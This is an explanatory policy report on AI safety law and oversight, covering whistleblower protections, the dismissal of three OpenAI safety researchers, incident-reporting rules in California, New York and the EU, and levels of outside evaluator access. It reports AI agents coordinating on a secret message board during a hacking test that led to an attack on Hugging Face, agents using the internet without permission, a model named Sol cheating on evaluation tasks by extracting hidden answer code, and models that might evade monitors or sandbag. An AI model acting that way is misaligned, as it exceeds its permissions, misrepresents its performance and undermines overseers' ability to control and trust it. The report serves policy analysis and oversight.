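Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally, send them monthly updates, and pass the reports to directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. From 2027, the attorney general will publish anonymised totals of the reports his office receives.

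The protection has gaps. An engineer outside the safety teams who notices a problem may not qualify, although an older Californian law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. The threshold for catastrophic risk is high, and someone who sees that a sandbox doesn't fully contain a model may not be sure that the flaw could lead to 50 deaths. Breaking a published framework can count as breaking the law, but if a company narrows its framework, staff can report less under that heading. The protection also doesn't cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators.

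### The dismissals at OpenAI

The last gap matters for Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had pushed for an agreement between companies to keep models' chains of thought readable. Wang had signed a letter calling for slower AI development.

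On 1 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed the three because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so.

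Korbak and Balesni connected their dismissals to their contact with outside groups. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job, and he believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to third-party safety organisations, and that he took this to suggest he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

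A Wall Street Journal investigation of 23 October, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gave much of the background to the dismissals. On 1 September, The Information had reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had hired him as a contractor for its investigation. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

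Much of the contact was apparently authorised. OpenAI had named Korbak to the team working with METR, and Balesni says it had given him permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, with company secrets removed. The dispute is therefore about what else the researchers may have shared, and through which channel. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak replied that disappearing messages are basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

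Wang's case looks different. She said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what its complaint against her was.

OpenAI has since referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. The timing fits both explanations, because the dismissals came a few weeks after both METR's damaging report and the leak. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* notes that most outsiders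 who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's history. In 2024, the company had dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. But a history of disputed dismissals is weak evidence about what these three people did.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to pull back from outside evaluators. It has not done so, at least formally, and in November it announced embedded assessments with four evaluators, including METR. The researchers' other fear is harder to check. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. An evaluator working inside a company depends on staff to volunteer what isn't in the documents, and can't easily tell how often they stay silent.

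SB 53 might not help the three researchers much, because it doesn't protect disclosures to METR. Their warnings inside OpenAI might qualify if they reported them to the right people and had reasonable cause to believe the danger was grave enough. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the researchers had shared and with whom, and to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. California's attorney general has invited anyone with information relevant to his lawsuit to contact his office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Reporting to the attorney general is one of the channels SB 53 protects for safety staff at OpenAI.

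In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. By mid-October, Anthropic had told its own employees that they should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models.

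## What the law makes developers tell regulators

In 2025, Google published its safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late, which broke at most a voluntary commitment. A large developer that did the same today could be breaking Californian law, because SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, made safety frameworks and a basic kind of system card compulsory. SB 53 also requires developers to send the state some information that the public doesn't see. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, and the European Union has been able to enforce its rules on the most capable models since August 2026.

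Before SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and then convened experts to work out another approach (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains the idea behind the law. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The text of the law has much more about companies' risk management and disclosure than about government verification.

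### Who has to report in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A single chip doing 10^15 operations a second would take over 3,000 years to reach that threshold, so only developers with very large data centres are covered.

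A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments in public or tell the state about risks from internal use. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but had no revenue would therefore be exempt from most of the law's requirements, however capable its models were. Smaller frontier developers must still publish some basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the section on fines applies only to large ones.

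SB 53 defines a frontier model by the amount of computing that went into it, so a developer can't exempt a model simply by saying, as OpenAI did of GPT-4.1, that it isn't a frontier model. But companies rarely disclose that amount, so outsiders may struggle to tell which models the law covers. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered.

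### What the public gets

A large developer has to publish its safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, protection of unreleased models against theft, the use of outside evaluators, and risks from internal use. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

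The law doesn't specify how strict a framework must be. Because a company can now be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a new reason to write a vague one. Under SB 53, xAI's "may utilize" would carry less risk of a fine than OpenAI's firmer promise about High models. But companies also have a reason to keep firm promises they have already made, since they must publicly justify weakening them.

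The second public document is the transparency report, due no later than the day a developer makes a new or substantially modified model available to others. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and anything else they did to follow their framework. They can put all this in a system card.

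A large developer can therefore no longer publish a new model's card weeks after releasing the model. But the law exempts models given to outsiders primarily for development or evaluation. A company might argue that this exemption covers an "experimental" release, which is what Google called the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. That argument looks weak if millions of people are using the model for ordinary work.

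The law requires little detail. A large developer could lawfully summarise its biological tests in one paragraph, without giving the number of attempts, the prompts or the scores of human experts, and could report that outside evaluators played no part. Most of the omissions that Reed and colleagues criticised in the 2025 reports would still be lawful.

SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bars large developers from making them about how well they follow their frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that said a badly tested filter worked could therefore still be liable, even if it sincerely believed the claim.

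### Redactions

Developers may redact these public documents only where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, they must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without revealing the protected information. They must keep the unredacted text for five years.

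The rules do not list commercial sensitivity alone as a reason to withhold information, so a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing or merely useful to a competitor would have to argue that it was a trade secret. METR drew a similar distinction in its March review of Anthropic's redactions.

But no official has the job of comparing the redacted version with the full text. Under the five-year rule, the attorney general could obtain the full text in an investigation, but that might happen years after anyone could have used the information. The redaction rules would also matter more if the law required detailed reports. A company asked for a summary can leave a fact out, and then it has no redaction to mark or justify.

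### What only the state gets

California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), best known for its work on earthquakes and wildfires, receives two kinds of confidential report from developers.

The first is a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of a large developer's frontier models. The company sends one every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and communicates to the office in writing. The word "any" leaves it unclear whether a company has to carry out such an assessment. It probably does, because its framework must describe how it assesses these risks and it must comply with the framework. But a company could write a framework that calls for very few assessments, and it would then have very little to summarise.

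The second is a report of a critical safety incident, which every frontier developer must send within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use.

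Members of the public can also report incidents through the same online portal, which is described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Early in 2026, developers did not yet have a portal. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, noted that the office had only posted contact details to use in the meantime.

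Journalists can't obtain either kind of report with a public-records request. SB 53 exempts both, along with reports from employees, because the California Legislature said they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold the details of an unfixed security flaw, but the exemption has no time limit, and the reason is less convincing for withholding an entire report years after the company has fixed the flaw.

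### Whether the Hugging Face attack counted

Four kinds of event qualify as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

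The attack on Hugging Face did not kill or injure anyone, and it fell well short of the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that the law's definition of catastrophic risk requires. Only the last item could apply. One could argue that it does, because OpenAI's agents coordinated on a secret message board during a test meant to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. OpenAI could reply that nothing in their behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it is the first to decide whether the behaviour qualifies.

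In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) judges that the attack fell outside SB 53 and reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks this was a mistake. Newsom also seems to have seen a gap. On 18 September, in *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), he asked officials to consider widening the definition to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", specifically including those that large developers had recently reported.

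The deadline would have been uncertain even if the attack had counted. Developers have 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, but the law doesn't define "discover", according to Mondaq's guide. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July, which would have made a report due by 4 August. If the alarm of 27 June counted as discovery of a loss of control, the report would have been due by 12 July, when the attack was still going on. If discovery dated from 26 May, when a team first saw agents using the internet without permission, the report would have been due by 10 June, a month before the attack began. Companies therefore have a perverse incentive to investigate slowly, because later discovery means a later deadline.

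OpenAI itself wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models, during training and testing, for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That would cover events like the Hugging Face attack. But the proposal, as Engadget quotes it, is about monitoring, which a company could do well without reporting anything to the state.

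On 18 November California published recommendations that include wider incident reporting and more information about the use of AI to automate AI research. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also lists baseline standards set by the state and power to order an emergency shutdown. These are proposals, so the current, narrower definition of an incident remains the law until the legislature changes it.

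### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She thought it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought it much closer to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and share a definition of catastrophic risk. A large developer can probably publish one set of documents for both states.

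New York's law differs from California's mostly in what the state learns and how fast. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Counting from 20 July, a report on the Hugging Face attack would have been due on 23 July instead of 4 August. But the shorter deadline doesn't help with incidents that developers don't have to report, and at least two of New York's categories closely match California's. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* includes loss of control only where it causes death or injury, and deception only where it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

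New York's regulator appears to have stronger formal powers than California's. The law creates a dedicated office inside the Department of Financial Services, an agency used to supervising banks and insurers, and allows it to make rules. California's OES has no comparable general power under SB 53. The New York office could in principle require more detail as it learns what companies leave out.

It may also have more dependable funding. The amended bill requires large developers to file a statement with the department identifying the company and, if it is privately held, its owners. They must also pay a share of the cost of administering these disclosures, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, which describes both duties. When Hochul first signed the law, Government Technology reported that the office will also assess large developers and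 publish a report every year.

The amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). Failing to file the company statement costs $1,000 a day, which would take more than two and a half years to add up to $1 million.

Illinois has passed a law of the same general kind, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

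### The European Union

Europe's rules give the regulator much more information than California's do, though they probably give the public less. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the strictest cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

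Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter is for developers of the most advanced models. Outside experts led the drafting, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marta Ziosi, who later helped write *Trust but Verify*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code voluntary but expects its safety chapter to influence practice elsewhere. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

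A signatory has to give the Commission's AI Office a model report before it puts a model on the European market. The report describes how the company identified and analysed the systemic risks and what it has done to reduce them, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It resembles a system card, but the company writes it for officials, who must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information under the AI Act. The company therefore has less excuse for leaving out the details that Reed and colleagues looked for in public reports.

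The public gets a summary of the framework and the model report only to the extent that publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. Because the company is the first to judge what is necessary, Europeans may in practice depend on the cards that developers publish for California.

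Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office. According to BCLP, they have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Neither category requires a death or $1 billion in damage, so Europe's rules could plausibly cover a hacking incident that California's missed. It is less clear that they would have covered the Hugging Face attack, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI had not put on the market.

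Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall. For models already on the market when the rules began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it incorrect or misleading information. A company with turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. Under SB 53 the maximum is $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

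The power to request information may be the most useful of these, because officials can ask about whatever a model report leaves out. But the Act does not require the Commission to announce its requests, so outsiders may hear of one only if the Commission or the company chooses to mention it.

### The three systems compared

The European column assumes a company that follows the code of practice.

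| Information | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Regulator; public summary only where necessary |
| Risk assessments for a newly released model | Public, in summary | Public, in summary | Regulator, in a model report; public summary only where necessary |
| Extent of outside testing before release | Public, in summary | Public, in summary | Regulator, as part of the evidence in the model report |
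| Serious incidents | Regulator only, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Regulator, within 72 hours | Regulator, within 2 days for critical infrastructure or 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| How the company manages risk from internal use | Public, in the framework | Public, in the framework | Regulator, as far as the framework covers it |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Regulator only, in summary | Probably regulator only, in summary | Not required while use is purely internal |

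New York's entry in the last row is uncertain. The state's new office has two reporting channels. California's portal takes two kinds of report, incidents and internal-use summaries, and New York has copied so much of SB 53 that its second channel is probably for internal-use summaries too.

### One assessment in three places

Suppose a large developer discovers in February 2027 that its newest coding model, which only its own staff use, can sometimes disable a monitor. The safety team describes nine cases in a 40-page assessment and concludes that the risk of a catastrophe is low.

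In California, the company sends OES a summary on its next scheduled date, perhaps in April. SB 53 sets no minimum length, so the summary could be two pages that give the conclusion and mention "some cases" of interference with monitoring. OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The summary is exempt from the public-records law, so a journalist could not use that law to obtain it. The public can read in the company's framework how it manages risks of this kind, but would not learn that the model has disabled a monitor.

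That could change if the company decides to sell the model in June. Its transparency report must then summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework. The framework has to cover internal use, so the February assessment arguably belongs in the report. The company might reply that this duty covers only the risks of releasing the model, and the law is unclear on this. If the company never releases the model, it does not have to produce a transparency report.

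New York probably receives the same summary on a similar schedule. Its office could make a rule on what the summary must contain, such as the number of times a model got round a safeguard. Officials there may therefore be more likely than California's to learn of the nine cases.

In Europe, the company may not have to send anything. The preamble to the AI Act excludes models used purely for internal processes, provided that these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company and the Commission could disagree about whether writing the code for next year's chatbot is "essential" to that chatbot. Staff will have been using the model for four months by the time the company puts it on the European market. The company then has to file a model report that covers the systemic risks, and the Commission can ask for the full 40 pages.

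The gap that Kwon and Casper found in the rules on internal use is therefore still partly open. California learns about internal use before the Commission does, but has only weak powers to follow up. The Commission can demand the document itself, though it may not know the document exists until the model is on sale.

Even California may learn about a model too late, because its three-month schedule leaves long gaps between reports, as would the 90-day schedule that Charnock and colleagues proposed. A company that filed on 1 July and 1 October could have left a model like Astra out of its reports until a month after the model's release.

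### What confidential filing achieves

There are good reasons to give officials information that the public can't see. A company will describe a weakness in its monitoring more frankly if attackers and competitors can't read about it. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers private statements, so a company could be fined for falsely reassuring OES. Officials can also check whether a company's confidential summary matches its public framework.

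Whether they will notice depends on what the office can do with the reports. SB 53 requires it to review incident reports, and allows it and the attorney general to pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The office must protect the summaries of internal risk, but the law doesn't require it to review them or expressly allow it to pass them on. The law also gives the office no specific power to ask a company questions, inspect its systems or see the assessment behind a summary.

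That last weakness is serious, judging by METR's experience with Anthropic. METR had the full pilot report, but a mistake in it came to light only after METR asked questions. An official with a two-page summary and no right to ask questions is in a worse position than METR was, and probably can't do the verification that Singer and colleagues describe. Newsom's executive order asked for advice on having outside organisations verify the required documents, which suggests that he also thought the existing checks might be inadequate.

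Sorting incident reports takes staff who can tell a trivial report from an alarming one, and Singer and colleagues regard this sorting as one of the choices that will determine how well California manages these risks. At least one such person, Michael Chen, who worked on *Trust but Verify* at the University of Oxford, has since moved to OES. Two other contributors to that report have moved to companies that the law regulates. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of its advisers, is at OpenAI. A state emergency office will often have trouble competing with such employers for staff.

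The public will not learn much directly from OES. From January 2027, it must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymised and aggregated form, and without trade secrets or anything that would endanger security. Only a handful of companies are large enough to file, so even a short description of an incident might identify the company, and OES may say very little as a result. The report doesn't have to cover the internal-use summaries, or even say how many arrived or which companies failed to send one.

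In November 2026, nobody outside the government could therefore judge from official reports how the confidential channel was working. If the first annual report contains few or no incidents, this may reflect the legal definition of a critical safety incident more than the safety of the models. Quite possibly, few or none of the incidents that OpenAI acknowledged to California's investigators met that definition.

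Federal policy could weaken the channel further. OES may accept a federal reporting scheme in place of its own if the federal requirements are at least substantially equivalent, even if that scheme doesn't require any reports to California. SB 53 also doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. Government Technology reported that by the time New York's law was first signed, a federal executive order had already threatened states' broadband funding in an effort to limit state regulation of AI.

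### Demands from prosecutors, the FTC and Congress

Scheduled reports cover what a law requires, but investigators can also ask about what has gone wrong. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, and he can also use the ordinary powers of his office, as Bonta did when he subpoenaed OpenAI. The state says he learned of far more incidents than the company had made public, but got few details. A prosecutor who has issued a subpoena can go to court to seek the rest, though this can take months.

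The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, can demand documents in an investigation and can also order companies to answer detailed questions in writing. It has no special authority over AI safety, so it would mainly rely on its power over deceptive business practices, which could cover a company that advertised safeguards it didn't have. Like OES, it keeps much of what it collects confidential, although a court case may make some of the evidence public.

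Congress can subpoena documents and hold public hearings, so it can sometimes give outsiders material that a regulator would keep confidential. Letters from individual members can't compel a reply. The House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI about the dismissed researchers could set a deadline and publish their questions, but they were in the minority party, which normally can't issue a subpoena without help from the majority.

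## What access outside evaluators get

Investigators such as Bonta can demand documents from a developer, but outside evaluators usually get only the access the developer chooses to give them. It may let them test a model, read internal records or talk to staff, and what they can conclude depends heavily on which of these it allows and for how long.

### Model, information and time

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, break access down into access to the model, information about it, and time. (Jacob Charnock also led the proposal with fifteen questions on internal use, but with different co-authors.)

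The most basic access is black-box access, in which the evaluator sends the model prompts and reads its outputs, sometimes along with its chain of thought. Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and train the model further on data they choose. White-box access lets the evaluator read and change the model's internal workings directly.

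Deeper access makes rare behaviour easier to find. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 1% of the time, a tester who asks 50 times has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of never seeing it. A tester who can read the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers may notice it on the first attempt. Black-box testing is also unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input sets off.

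The information a company gives outside evaluators can cover the training data, how the company deploys the model, its own test results and its safeguards. For test results, a company might give only an assurance, as when OpenAI once gave METR a formal statement that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own. At most, the company shares full reports and transcripts.

The European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed. In 2025, Apollo Research and the British government's institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026, an improvement but still half of the code's figure.

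Charnock and colleagues combine these components into three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts, outputs and chain of thought; versions from during training; versions without refusals or filters | Outline of training data; assurances about the company's own tests; some detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Whether the model has obvious weaknesses |
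| AL2 | Also further training, output probabilities and the filters' responses | Also how the company ran its tests and set up the model's tools | At least 20 business days | How capable the model is, with more confidence; where particular safeguards fail |
| AL3 | Also full access to the model's internals and to the filters | Also full test reports and transcripts, detailed contents of the training data, and rules on staff access | More than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate of the model's limits, including abilities it may be hiding |

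They think AL1 is suitable for a minor update, AL2 for a model much more capable than the last one, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. They also match the levels to three standards in the European code, though they acknowledge the code is open to interpretation. In January 2026 they considered AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, and no developer seemed to have given evaluators more than 20 business days.

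More of one component of access can't always make up for less of another. A full description of the training data won't reveal a backdoor that only white-box methods can find, and an evaluator with four days can't make much use of a thousand pages of documents.

The levels cover model testing and little of what the company does from day to day. An evaluator with AL3 access could know a great deal about a model and still not know whether anyone was monitoring it on a given day.

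### Testing the product is not testing the model

Suppose an evaluator sends a public chatbot 100 requests for help with making a virus more dangerous, and the chatbot refuses all of them. The evaluator can't tell from the refusals whether the model behind the chatbot could have answered 5 of the requests usefully or 80.

The evaluator can therefore report that the product blocked these 100 requests. That result doesn't show what the model could do for someone who stole it, a user who got past the filter, or staff who use it with the safeguards off. To find that out, the evaluator needs a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer any request, with the filters switched off. Even then, a low score might mean that the model is deliberately underperforming, which is one reason evaluators ask to see its chain of thought.

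OpenAI (2026) pointed out in August that tests with lowered safeguards measure a model's underlying capability, not how it ordinarily behaves in public. Showing that a filter works therefore requires testing the model with the filter on.

Testing without safeguards has its own dangers. In the same post, OpenAI disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond a test's intended boundaries. Developers also worry that a leak could show attackers how to get round a filter, or show competitors how a model works. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly deal with these risks through secure connections, limited accounts and on-site work.

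### More depth, less time

In 2023 and 2024, outside evaluators mostly sent prompts to a model and read its responses. Many evaluations treated models like chatbots, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). But developers sometimes let outsiders train a model further or see its output probabilities.

According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days with its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester called this reckless. OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, through automated tools and tests of near-final models.

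Some outside testers got deeper access even as testing periods were getting shorter. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers of o3 received early versions from training as well as release candidates. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers of GPT-5's biological and hacking abilities tried the model with and without its safeguards, and several organisations could read its chain of thought. These were exceptions to OpenAI's default of providing models that were ready for the public or intended for it.

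OpenAI also sometimes asked outsiders to check its methods instead of running their own tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained the model to be as dangerous as possible to see how much harm an attacker could do with it. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this experiment. Reviewers instead read the results over several weeks and recommended changes, and OpenAI published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected others. Such a review can catch a badly designed experiment, but the reviewers depend on the company for the data.

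By early 2026, METR was examining models that the public couldn't use. METR reported that, for its May assessment of the risks from internal use, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and see non-public evidence about how the companies controlled their agents. It wrote each company a private report as well as the public one.

### What OpenAI supplied for GPT-5.6 Sol

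Testing before a release was still more limited. For METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided:

- the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer restrictions, both through an API;
- Sol's raw chain of thought, also through the API;
- a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for outside testers;
- updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's May assessment.

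It also shared some benchmark scores and told METR about internal incidents. Under the taxonomy, this is black-box access to the model, with slightly more information than the minimum.

METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. It ran into trouble because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

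| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI capabilities. With the access it had, METR could discover the cheating but could not produce an independent measurement to support that conclusion.

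METR was somewhat reassured about a second question, whether OpenAI would notice a dangerously misaligned model. Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring of internal use had found relevant incidents, which OpenAI passed on. However, METR warned that later models might learn to evade the monitors, and that nobody could check for this in a traditional pre-release test because doing so required deep access to internal systems.

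The attack on Hugging Face, in which Sol took part, showed within weeks how much this mattered. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the tests that led to the attack. An evaluator who connects through an API can see how a model behaves, but not which of the company's other systems are monitored.

### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test models before release. They get access through voluntary agreements, as private evaluators do. In August 2024, Sam Altman promised CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, early access to OpenAI's next model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company as one of the first to sign such agreements.

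Both institutes have seen details of safeguards that companies rarely show anyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic gave them several versions of their filters, information on how the safeguards were built, lists of known weaknesses, parts of the content rules and the scores the filters assigned to particular requests. A tester can use the scores to see whether a request was only narrowly blocked, and reword it accordingly. Charnock and colleagues give this as an example of the current state of the art, and mention no private evaluator that had received as much.

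A government can lose access as well. In September 2026 the British institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Claude Fable 5.1 is the same model with more safeguards, so if the British testers could use only Fable, they were in the same position as the evaluator that received 100 refusals.

The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't name the others. Asked about access, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about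 the permanence of any outcome".

### METR inside Anthropic

The risks that METR couldn't check through an API depend on how a company uses and controls its models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), by Charnock and other colleagues, recommends that evaluators work inside the company to examine these risks. It lists the kinds of access this could involve: monitoring systems, training environments and internal models; interviews, meetings and messaging channels; and internal documents.

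In a small pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site, and the computers OpenAI lent them stayed in the building.

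Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, goes further. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, Reuters reported. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Staff who can speak freely might mention a problem like the mistake in the 2025 pilot report without being asked.

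METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture (design) of the models. The first two exclusions are easy to defend, though without customer data METR can't use real conversations to check how often Anthropic's filters miss something. Excluding architecture could be more of a problem. If Anthropic adopted a technique that revealed less of a model's thinking, as OpenAI reportedly did with Astra, and classed it as architecture, METR could test the effects but might not learn what caused them.

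Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR was the only evaluator in the top one in October:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
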